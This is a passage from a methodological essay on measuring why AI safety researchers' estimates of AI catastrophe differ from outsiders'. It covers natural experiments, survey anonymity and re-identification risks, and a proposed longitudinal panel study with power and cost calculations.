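Dividing by 0.3 also assumes that losing FTX funding changed people's estimates only by pushing them out of the field. One organiser of the follow-up survey suggested, in reply to a reader, that much of the community had been extremely deferential to its central organisations and that FTX had weakened this faith. A grantee who had adopted her p(doom) from people she trusted might lower it after the collapse while keeping her job, and the calculation would wrongly count that fall as an effect of leaving. The subtraction would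 remove this error if researchers funded by others lost just as much trust, but FTX grantees had more reason to feel betrayed.

Finally, researchers must group people by who funded them in November 2022 and follow everyone in each group. Some grantees found new funders, who presumably chose the people they thought most promising. Leaving those grantees out, or losing touch with people who left the field, would reintroduce selection.

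Even if every assumption held, the field was probably too small for a precise estimate. With 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 15 points in individual changes, the estimate of −10 would have a margin of error of about 14 points. Reducing that to 5 points would take nearly 800 people in each group.

Estimates from before the collapse are also scarce. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ended in October 2022, so its participants gave their final forecasts just before both events. Surveying them again would show how their views have changed, but probably few of them depended on FTX.

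### Joining before or after the collapse

The same method could show whether the FTX collapse changed who enters the field. People who joined in 2023 have no earlier record as members, so researchers would have to compare baselines of different people. They could calculate how much the average baseline changed between people who joined through effective altruism groups before November 2022 and those who joined that way afterward, then subtract the change among people who joined through other routes, such as university machine learning departments. Later entrants by either route had seen ChatGPT, but FTX mattered mainly to those who came through effective altruism groups.

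This works only if ChatGPT changed the mix of entrants equally on both routes, which it probably didn't. Effective altruism groups had been discussing AI risk for years, while many students elsewhere first took it seriously in 2023, so ChatGPT may have changed the mix of entrants from outside those groups far more.

Researchers would also need baseline data from when each cohort joined, because the two cohorts could differ today even if FTX had no effect. In *EA Survey 2022*, for example, recent joiners were more satisfied than earlier cohorts, but those who had joined that year were less sure of staying.

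A cheaper test may already be possible with the 2022 survey, because people rated AI as a cause on different days. Researchers could compare ratings from before the collapse, from the weeks between the collapse and ChatGPT's release, and from December. Rethink Priorities did this for satisfaction and warned that more engaged members tend to respond early, so any comparison would have to adjust for engagement. The comparison would show only immediate effects on priorities, but the survey is the only source that can separate the two events by date.

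### Events during a monthly panel

A panel that is already running avoids some of these difficulties, because newcomers attracted by a new AI system can't change its average. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that, for this reason, LEAP may help distinguish genuine updating from noise. OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025, shortly after LEAP began its monthly surveys, looks like a good opportunity to do so.

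But LEAP's questions cover different subjects each month. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes the fourth wave, which covered AI research, company valuations and hiring. The institute did not repeat a question until spring 2026, and by then the panellists had seen many developments besides GPT-5. It has asked about AI catastrophes with mass deaths in only one wave, so no event of 2025 or 2026 yet offers a better test for p(doom).

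The institute could prepare for the next unexpected event by asking the same p(doom) question every month. If 264 people answered both before and after the event, and individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, the average change would have a margin of error of about 2 points. Asking a different quarter of the panel each month would be less tiresome for panellists, but comparing two of these groups would widen the margin to about 8 points if estimates varied as much as those at the Summit on Existential Security.

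## Anonymity and candour in a small, connected field

Asking panel members for their p(doom) every month also creates a record of what each one thinks. In AI safety, the people who run the survey may know the respondents' managers, and the survey's funder may also pay the respondents' salaries. A safety researcher who has come to doubt the danger has reason to worry about who will read that record, and so does an engineer at an AI company who privately expects a catastrophe. Fully anonymous answers would remove the worry, but then nobody could link a person's answers from one wave to the next.

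### How few facts identify someone

Deleting names offers little protection in a small field. Suppose a field has 1,000 people, and researchers release each person's answers with their employer type, role, year of entry and country. Say that 40% work at nonprofits, 30% at AI companies, 20% at universities and 10% in government. By role, 50% do technical research, 30% work on policy and 20% do something else. Equal numbers joined in each of ten years. The United States has 50% of them, Britain has 20%, and ten other countries have 3% each.

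If these facts are unrelated, the expected number of people who share all four is 1,000 multiplied by the four shares. For technical researchers at AI companies in the United States who joined in 2023, that is

1,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 7.5

The expected number of university policy researchers in one of the ten smaller countries who joined that year is 0.18, so anyone who fits that description is probably the only one. Across all 1,440 combinations of the four facts, about 270 of the 1,000 people would have a combination that nobody else shares, including more than 70% of those outside the United States and Britain. About 610 would be in groups of fewer than five.

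*K-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) defines a release as k-anonymous if each person's information can't be distinguished from that of at least k − 1 others in it. Researchers can raise k by using broader categories. With two five-year entry periods and three regions (the United States, Britain and elsewhere), only about two people in the invented field would be alone in their group. About 33 would still be in groups of fewer than five, so to reach k = 5 the researchers would have to merge more categories or leave those people out. If only half the field answered, the groups would be about half as large.

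Broader categories make the data less useful. An entry period from 2022 to 2026 would mix people who joined before ChatGPT with people who joined after it. It would also hide a burst of change in members' first months, one of the few patterns that researchers can separate from the effects of calendar year and entry year.

Even a k-anonymous file can expose respondents. If all five people in a group answered below 5%, anyone who knows that someone is in the group also knows roughly what she answered. Someone who has published her p(doom) on two dates might also be recognisable from her answers. Releasing only averages carries the same risk when groups are small. Five respondents to Bensinger's 2021 survey gave MIRI as their employer, and anyone who knew four of their answers could have worked out the fifth from the group's average.

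### What comments reveal

Written comments can identify people more easily than categories do. In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with some details removed. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) used AI agents to search the web for the work that 24 of the scientists had described, and traced six interviews to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) identified at least nine of the 125, although the researchers had to judge the matches by hand and couldn't be certain of them.

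AI systems have improved since then, and an agent looking for an AI safety researcher has far fewer people to consider. A comment about what "disempowerment" means could lead it to a blog post where the respondent makes the same argument. *Existential risk from AI survey results* describes optional boxes for comments and for the respondent's affiliation, which is a risky combination in a survey of about 117 people.

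The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security published answers only from attendees who agreed, and quoted some of their comments without names. Asking for consent protects respondents but makes the published sample self-selected, as the organisers acknowledge. If another 20 attendees had answered with an average of 20% and refused publication, the average for all respondents would have been about 30% instead of the published 34%. Anonymity also made the survey less credible to at least one reader, who said they put little faith in anonymous AI safety "experts".

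### Hashed email addresses

The Effective Altruism Survey's organisers linked 184 people across two surveys by hashing their email addresses. A hash function turns an address into a random-looking string that nobody can turn back into the address. The same address always produces the same string, so researchers can match people without storing their addresses.

But anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash each one and look for matches. Sandnes (2021), in *CANDIDATE*, calls this a phonebook attack. Acar, Englehardt and Narayanan, in *Four cents to deanonymize*, estimated that in 2018 a single rented machine could hash every email address in use, roughly five billion, in about a hundredth of a second for under 0.01 cents. In AI safety, an attacker would need only a conference mailing list.

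Such attacks have worked on a large scale. Wordfence's *Gravatar Advisory* (2016) reports that a researcher recovered 45% of the hashed addresses from a French political forum. Have I Been Pwned's *Gravatar Data Breach* reports that hackers recovered 114 million addresses after someone copied 167 million hashes from Gravatar, a service for profile pictures. The attacker may also be an organisation that already has the addresses. The US consumer protection agency, the FTC, alleged in 2022 that the counselling service BetterHelp had sent hashed addresses to Facebook, knowing that Facebook would reverse them. An employer could use its staff list to reverse hashes in the same way.

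Researchers can prevent this by adding a long secret string, called a salt, to every address before hashing it. The salt must be the same in every wave or the hashes won't match, and if it leaks, the phonebook attack works again. Hurford and Barnett don't say whether the survey's organisers used a salt.

### Codes that respondents make themselves

Instead of giving an address, respondents can build a code from facts that don't change, such as the first letter of their mother's name and the day of the month they were born. If they answer the same way each time, their codes match.

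Self-generated identification codes often fail to link a person's anonymous questionnaires across waves. *Self-generated identification codes for anonymous collection of longitudinal questionnaire data* (1984) reports that such codes linked 92% of school students over a month but 78% over a year. Grube, Morgan and Kearney, in *Using Self-Generated Identification Codes to Match Questionnaires in Panel Studies*, matched 71% of Irish students exactly after a month, and 88% when they allowed one part of the code to differ. Choi, Andres and colleagues (2025), in *Using self-generated identification codes to match anonymous longitudinal data*, matched 49% of Hong Kong students exactly after a year and another 24% partially.

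The losses can grow in a long panel. *Challenges in Assigning Panel Data With Cryptographic Self-generated Codes* (Beckord, 2024) describes a German study of youth crime that surveyed people 13 times between 2002 and 2019. By the last wave, researchers couldn't link 38% of those who answered. They later cut this to 15% by comparing the leftover codes with earlier waves. To confirm matches they compared handwriting, which an online panel can't do. The handwriting check mattered most when codes differed. Almost 96% of the pairs with identical codes and background details came from the same person, but fewer than 8% did when two parts of the code differed and the background details didn't have to match fully.

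People whose codes fail to link also differ from the rest. Women made up 54% of respondents in the last German wave but 62% of those originally linked. In Hong Kong, the students Choi and colleagues could match had more positive attitudes to the sexual health programme under study. If AI safety researchers who have lost interest in the subject fill in their codes carelessly, a panel will lose them even though they answered the survey.

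When one person's answers are wrongly linked to another's, the difference between them looks like a change of mind. Sandnes cites a study of 745 people in which codes linked 75.2% correctly and 2.7% to the wrong person, so about one link in 29 was false. If true changes in p(doom) have a standard deviation of 15 points, and estimates have a standard deviation of 24 points between people, as at the Summit, false links at that rate would add about a seventh to the variance of measured change. Some of them would look like very large changes of mind.

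Extra details can catch such errors. *Prosocial correlates of transformative experiences at secular multi-day mass gatherings* accepted codes that were at least 80% alike if age and gender also matched. In a field of 1,000 people, though, age and gender would help identify respondents. Colleagues who share a house may also know each other's birthdays and mothers' names, and so could reconstruct the codes.

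The organisers of the Harvard talk matched 89 people's anonymous answers from before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* doesn't explain how. Another 40 people seemed to answer only beforehand and 24 only afterwards, but if the matching method could fail, some people may have been counted in both groups.

### A key held outside the field

A third party can keep the list that links names to numbers, while the researchers see only the numbers and answers. In a Bond University health survey described in *Reflections on the Development and Implementation of a University Student Health*, a statistician replaced the students' own codes with new ones and kept the only record of how they matched. It matters who keeps the list. For *Changes in Japanese Junior High School Students' Sense of Coherence*, one person at each school kept the list of names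 locked away. In AI safety, the equivalent would be giving the list to someone at each respondent's employer.

A university survey office with no ties to the field would be a better choice. It could send invitations, update addresses, pay people and remind those who don't reply, all without seeing their answers. This would lose far fewer links between waves than codes do, which matters more in a field of 1,000 than in a city's schools. Respondents would still have to trust the office, and a court order or a leak could expose them. Destroying the list after the last wave would limit the danger, but the researchers could then never contact the same people again.

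### Evidence on anonymity and honesty

With a third party, researchers can promise confidentiality but not anonymity, because someone could still identify each respondent. Experiments suggest that people notice the difference. Anthony Ong and David Weiss (2000) asked students about cheating, already knowing which of the students had cheated. About three-quarters of the cheaters admitted it when promised anonymity, but only about a quarter did when promised confidentiality.

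In three experiments with students, Yphtach Lelkes, Jon Krosnick and colleagues (2012) found that complete anonymity sometimes led people to report more undesirable things about themselves, but consistently made their reports less accurate. People may take less care when they can't be held to account. For p(doom), that would add noise to a number that many people already give carelessly.

Economics, another small profession, offers a parallel. *Anonymous Attention and Abuse* (Ederer, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jensen, 2025) describes an anonymous forum for economists that has both candid discussion and a great deal of abuse. Economists who post there may be unusual, so the forum can't show what their colleagues would say anonymously.

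Nobody appears to have tested whether anonymity changes the p(doom) people report. People at a safety nonprofit may hide low estimates because their jobs and friendships depend on the danger being real, while staff at an AI company may hide high ones because a leaked 40% would embarrass an employer that is building the technology. Field describes an online debate that has become tribal, with name-calling on both sides, which gives people another reason to stay close to their group's view. If safety staff and company staff all privately believe 15%, but safety staff say 20% and company staff say 10%, a survey will find a false gap of 10 points.

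Researchers could measure this by randomly assigning half of a sample to a fully anonymous survey and the other half to the usual linked one. With 200 people in each half and the Summit's spread of answers, the difference between the halves would have a margin of error of just under 5 points.

### Hiding answers behind a coin

Randomised response lets people answer honestly without revealing their view. Suppose researchers ask safety staff whether their p(doom) is below 5%. Each person privately flips a coin. On heads she answers truthfully, and on tails she flips again and says yes for heads and no for tails. Nobody can tell whether a yes is true, but half of all answers are truthful and a quarter are forced yeses, so

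share saying yes = 0.5 × true share + 0.25

true share = 2 × (share saying yes − 0.25)

If the true share is 20%, then 35% will say yes. Doubling the result quadruples its variance, so with n respondents

variance with the coin = 4 × 0.35 × 0.65 / n = 0.91 / n

variance of a direct question = 0.2 × 0.8 / n = 0.16 / n

The coin therefore requires 5.7 times as many people for the same precision. By the usual formula, a margin of error of 5 points requires about 250 people with a direct question and 1,400 with the coin. Even if all 1,000 people in the invented field took part, so that there was no sampling error, the coin flips would leave a margin of 5.4 points. For the change between two waves, the margin would be 7.6 points. Repeated waves would also weaken the protection, since someone who says yes twelve times in a row is probably telling the truth.

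A list experiment doesn't need the coin. A random half of the sample sees four harmless statements, such as "I have lived abroad", and each person reports only how many apply to her. The other half sees the same four plus "My p(doom) is below 5%". The difference between the two average counts estimates the share to whom the extra statement applies. But the harmless statements add a lot of noise. If the counts for those four have a standard deviation of 1, a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires about 6,600 people. Carefully chosen statements might halve that standard deviation, but the experiment would still need about 2,000 people.

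Neither method shows how any one person's estimate changed. Both would suit a survey of all machine learning researchers much better than one of AI safety staff.

### Misreporting that changes after joining

A panel can tolerate some dishonesty. If misreporting is the amount a person adds to her true estimate, then

reported change = true change + (later misreporting − earlier misreporting)

Someone who always reports 5 points more than she believes will show the right change in percentage points, but her baseline will be 5 points too high and will inflate the estimate of entry selection. In log-odds, the change will be wrong too. If her belief rises from 5% to 10%, the true change is 0.75, but her reports of 10% and then 15% give a change of only 0.46.

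Misreporting that grows after people join is much more damaging. Suppose a newcomer honestly gives 20% before she starts work. A year later she still believes 20%, but her colleagues are all more worried, so she says 26%. The panel will record a rise of 6 points, and subtracting the change among outsiders won't remove it, because outsiders have no such colleagues. Someone who joins an AI company's safety team might instead come to believe 30% while still saying 20%, and the panel would record no change.

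People who leave might reveal the problem. If a member who has been exaggerating goes back to 20% as soon as she has a job elsewhere, the drop suggests that she had been under pressure. But she may also have left because she had stopped worrying.

Researchers could instead compare anonymous and linked answers separately among newcomers and established members. If the two kinds of answer differ more among established members, misreporting probably grows with time in the field. But with 200 people in each of the four groups, the estimate of that growth would have a margin of error of almost 7 points. The test would need 800 of the field's 1,000 people and could still miss the 6-point exaggeration in the example.

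## A study that could separate the three sources

A single study could measure entry selection, retention selection and excess change if it reached people early enough and kept track of them afterwards, but nobody has run one. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are assumptions unless a source is named.

### Whom to recruit

Many fellowship applicants have read about AI risk for years, so the study would recruit people before that stage. It would enroll 4,000 people as they sign up for introductory courses on AI safety, and 2,000 machine learning graduate students chosen at random from department lists. Most of the students will never work on AI safety, and they would form the comparison group. Most of the people who later join the field would come from the courses. People who sign up for a course have already heard something about the subject, so the first survey should record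 when they first read about it.

Everyone would answer at the start and after 6, 18 and 36 months, whatever they did in between. By the end, some would have joined the field and stayed, some joined and left, some applied without success, and the rest never applied.

Course sign-ups should also take the survey at month 2, because some people now enter the field quickly. Kairos, which runs the SPAR research programme and supports university AI safety groups, estimates that its most promising participants start having an impact within about 5 to 9 months. When it began in 2024, it expected this to take one to three years. Without the extra survey, the fastest of them would give only one risk estimate before entering the field.

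Rejected applicants are hard to define, since many apply again elsewhere. *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please* sketches a path from a university group through four training programmes to a research job. Its author, who directs an organisation that recruits for the field, has filled in more than ten applications. People who never get in anywhere are probably less determined or less skilled than those who succeed at the third attempt. Researchers should therefore also compare people by the first decision they received, as in a regression discontinuity study.

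### Questions and records

The survey should take about five minutes and ask for:

- the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and separately the probability that it permanently disempowers humanity without extinction;
- an answer to AI Impacts' direct question in its original wording, typed as a number, for comparison with the 16.2% mean from 2023;
- the probability that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050, under LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios and once with no scenario;
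- the number of friends and colleagues who work on AI safety;
- the lifetime chance of dying from lightning, as a check on how people use small probabilities.

A separate team that can't see the survey answers would record who is in the field by looking up all 6,000 people every six months, including those who had stopped replying. Kairos has used a similar method on its past participants. An AI agent searched for people in full-time safety roles, staff checked each match, and they found about 80. In this study, joining the field could mean starting a paid post of at least three months whose main purpose is to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and leaving could mean six months without one. A survey office outside the field would hold the key that links names, jobs and answers.

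The answers and records would fill the decomposition as follows:

| Term | Estimate |
|---|---|
| B_P | Month-0 average of students who never join |
| N_P | The same students' average at month 36 |
| B_E | Month-0 average of everyone who joins |
| B_S | Month-0 average of joiners still in the field at month 36 |
| N_S | The same joiners' average at month 36 |

The estimates of entry selection and retention selection use only month-0 answers and job records, so they include people who ignore every later survey. Survey attrition can therefore bias only the estimate of excess change.

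If month 0 is the baseline, a rise in someone's estimate between signing up for a course and starting a job counts as excess change, even though they weren't yet in the field. If the baseline were their last answer before the job, the same rise would count as entry selection. The researchers should keep month 0 and report excess change in two parts, before and after joining the field.

### How many people

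Statistical power is the chance that a study gets a significant result when the effect is real. To have 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a study of change within one group needs

n = (2.8 × s / d)²

where s is the standard deviation of individual changes and d is the smallest average change worth detecting. With a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a 3-point change takes (2.8 × 15 / 3)² = 196 people. With 49 people, the number whose forecasts of machine intelligence Zhang and colleagues could match, the smallest detectable change is 6 points. They acknowledged that their panel made changes within individuals difficult to test, and called for larger samples followed for longer than three years.

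The 15 points are an assumption, and published data suggest it is optimistic. The counts in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* imply a standard deviation of at least 11 points over a single evening, though this figure is rough because the answer ranges were wide. Over three years, people have much more time to change their minds.

The standard deviation also depends on how well first answers predict later ones. If answers are equally spread out in both waves, then

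standard deviation of change = standard deviation between people × √(2 × (1 − correlation))

If p(doom) estimates are as spread out as at the Summit on Existential Security, where the standard deviation was 24 points, a standard deviation of 15 points for changes would require a correlation of 0.80 between people's first and second answers. Answers to single survey questions are often less stable than that. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.47 for Americans who rated their willingness to take financial risks in 2007 and again in 2009, even though the average answer barely moved. At 0.47, changes in p(doom) would have a standard deviation of about 25 points. That is probably near the top of the plausible range, because willingness to take risks is a different kind of judgement and newcomers may disagree with one another less than Summit attendees do.

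No published figure can replace the assumption, so the table gives the number of people needed to detect 3 points under three values.

| Standard deviation of change | One group | Each of two equal groups | Each group, if 40% stop answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 196 | 392 | 653 |
| 20 points | 348 | 697 | 1,161 |
| 25 points | 544 | 1,089 | 1,815 |

Comparing two groups doubles the number of people needed in each, because both averages contain error. To end with 392 people after losing 40%, the researchers must start with 392 / 0.6, or about 653. After the month-6 survey, they could calculate the real standard deviation for the whole sample, without looking at differences between groups, and recruit more people if necessary.

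The real groups would be far from equal, since researchers can't choose who joins. If 10% of the course sign-ups and 2% of the students joined, there would be 440 joiners. If a fifth of them left the field and 60% of the rest answered at month 36, 211 would remain, alongside 1,176 students who had never joined. The smallest detectable excess change would be

2.8 × 15 × √(1/211 + 1/1,176) ≈ 3.1 points

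The smallest excess change the study could detect would be 4.2 points with a standard deviation of 20 and 5.2 points with a standard deviation of 25. The gap between Summit attendees and AI researchers is about 18 points, so even with the larger standard deviation, the study could detect an excess change a third as large as that gap.

The smallest change the study could detect depends as much on the share of sign-ups who join the field as on the standard deviation. About a third of the people in BlueDot's 2022 alignment course who weren't already in the field worked in it two years later, but that course probably attracted people who were further along. If only 5% of sign-ups joined, the smallest detectable change would rise from 3.1 to 4.1 points.

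The two selection terms would be more precise. If answers varied as much as the Summit's, the margin of error would be about 2.5 points for entry selection. It would be only about 1 point for retention selection, because only a fifth of the joiners leave.

### What each explanation predicts

The next table shows invented results for cases where only one process operates. Each cell gives average estimates at months 0, 6 and 36. Everyone who joins does so after month 6.

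| Only process at work | Never applied | Rejected | Joined and stayed | Joined and left (month 0 only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry selection | 8, 8, 8% | 24, 24, 24% | 24, 24, 24% | 24% |
| Retention selection | 8, 8, 8% | 8, 8, 8% | 9.5, 9.5, 9.5% | 2% |
| Change after joining | 8, 8, 8% | 8, 8, 8% | 8, 8, 24% | 8% |
| Common response to news | 8, 9, 14% | 8, 9, 14% | 8, 9, 14% | 8% |
| Rise already under way | 8, 8, 8% | 8, 10, 20% | 8, 10, 20% | 8% |

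The figures for entry selection depend on the assumption that worried people choose to apply. If selectors instead picked the worried applicants from an ordinary pool, the rejected applicants would start with low risk estimates.

The gap in the retention row is small because only a fifth of the joiners leave. For the stayers to average 24%, at least two-thirds of the joiners would have to leave, even if every leaver started at 0%.

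If news raises members' and outsiders' risk estimates equally, all three terms stay at zero. But news also changes who joins. Kairos reports that SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and that many applicants say recent events, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, prompted their interest. The people who apply may be those who react strongly to such events. Members and outsiders would then respond differently to news, and the results would look like the table's last row.

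### Detecting a rise that began before joining

In the last row, joiners who stayed gain 12 points relative to people who never applied, although joining the field had no effect on anyone. The answers at months 0 and 6 show the problem, because future joiners gain 2 points before any of them starts work.

If about 250 future joiners answered both early surveys, that early trend would be too imprecise to extend to month 36 and subtract. Their 2-point gain would have a margin of error of about 2 points, and extending the trend over the next 30 months would multiply the error by five, to 10 points. The trend might also flatten out by itself.

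A better comparison would match joiners with rejected applicants whose estimates had risen equally fast before the decision. If 800 of the recruits applied and never got in, and 480 of them answered at month 36, this comparison could detect a difference of about 3.5 points. Rejection may also change people's estimates, since it gives them a motive to decide that the danger was exaggerated. Course sign-ups who never applied, but whose estimates had risen at the same rate, would be a second comparison group without that problem.

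A third answer before joining helps to identify temporary alarm. Someone who gives 10% at month 0, 25% at month 6 and 12% at month 18, and then joins, was probably reacting at month 6 to something she had just read. People who join after month 18 would have three such answers. So would course sign-ups who join between months 6 and 18, because they also take the month-2 survey.

### Payment and drop-out

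The study would collect about 20,000 completed surveys, which would cost about $400,000 at $20 each. The pay per minute would be close to what LEAP pays its experts, who receive about $167 for a survey that takes the median expert 44 minutes, according to Murphy and colleagues. LEAP pays members of the public only $8 a survey. The Social Science Prediction Platform offers $200 for six months of forecasts on roughly 15–25 research projects, or about $8–13 a project, and pays only people who complete at least 80% of the surveys, according to its *About the Forecasting Panel*. An AI safety panel shouldn't copy the 80% rule, because it would stop paying people just as they began to lose interest.

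Kairos advertises generalist jobs with base salaries of $105,000–145,000. Employing one generalist for four years would cost about $500,000, and the survey office and job checks would probably bring the total to $1–1.5 million. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) recently gave Kairos $50 million for two years.

Keeping 60% of participants for three years would be harder than funding the study. Even LEAP, with monthly contact and much larger payments, may have lost a third of its experts and superforecasters in nine months. If only 24% answered at month 36, as in the recontact by Zhang and colleagues, the smallest detectable excess change would rise to 5 points, and dropout could bias the result by more than that.

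Higher payments may not stop people from dropping out. In *Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits*, the rate of pay had no significant effect on how many online participants stayed, and the findings favoured shorter gaps between sessions. The 18-month gap before the final survey is therefore a weak point. A one-minute message every six months, asking only for a current address and job, might help without asking about catastrophe again. Some people who don't reply will still need more determined follow-up.

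Recruiting the students is also difficult. Finding 2,000 would take more than 13,000 invitations at AI Impacts' 15% response rate and almost 29,000 at LEAP's 7%. High response rates in later surveys can hide these losses. Pew Research Center (2023) got answers from 92% of the panel members it invited to one survey, but the response rate was only 3% counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had dropped out.

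Repeated questions about extinction might also make people think about it more. *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (Amaya, Hatley and Lau, 2021) describes a test for this kind of effect. Pew randomly chose 1,000 panel members to receive no questions about news and media for 11 months, while 10,855 others were invited to six more surveys on the subject. At the end, 57% of those who had received no questions and 50% of those invited to the surveys said they followed government and current affairs most of the time. Amaya and colleagues think the frequently surveyed people had probably become more honest, and found no sign that the surveys had made anyone more interested in politics.

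Their panel covers many subjects, so repeated surveys could affect people more in a panel that asks only about AI. To check this, the study could survey a random fifth of the students only at months 0 and 36. Comparing how much their answers changed with how much the other students' did would show the effect of the extra surveys to within about 2 points.

### Plans in 2026

No study like this appears to be planned or under way. LEAP comes closest, and Murphy and colleagues intend to ask its recurring questions once a year. If the Forecasting Research Institute includes the catastrophe questions among them, a second wave could come in mid-2027, but it would include few people who were about to join AI safety.

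The other half could come from Talent Commons, a database Kairos is building of programme participants and job applicants who have agreed to share their information. Several organisations in the United States are testing it, and Kairos hopes it will eventually track the effects of training programmes. According to *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please*, a recruiter who wants another organisation's applicants currently has to ask for the list and search it by hand. A shared database would make it much easier to see who applied where, who got in and who applied again.

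Kairos doesn't mention collecting risk estimates in Talent Commons, and it shouldn't store them there, because employers will use the database to look for staff. It could instead ask people whether researchers may contact them and link their records to a separate survey. People can opt out at any time, and those who leave the field have the most reason to, so the study would still need to check participants' jobs itself. Most people will enter the database only when they apply to a programme, which is too late for a first estimate. Kairos already surveys participants before and after its programmes, but doesn't say whether it asks for p(doom).

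If recruitment began in spring 2027, the researchers could first estimate entry selection in late 2028, once the month-18 job checks showed who had joined the field. They could not estimate excess change until 2030. Both estimates would describe only people who entered the field after the study began.
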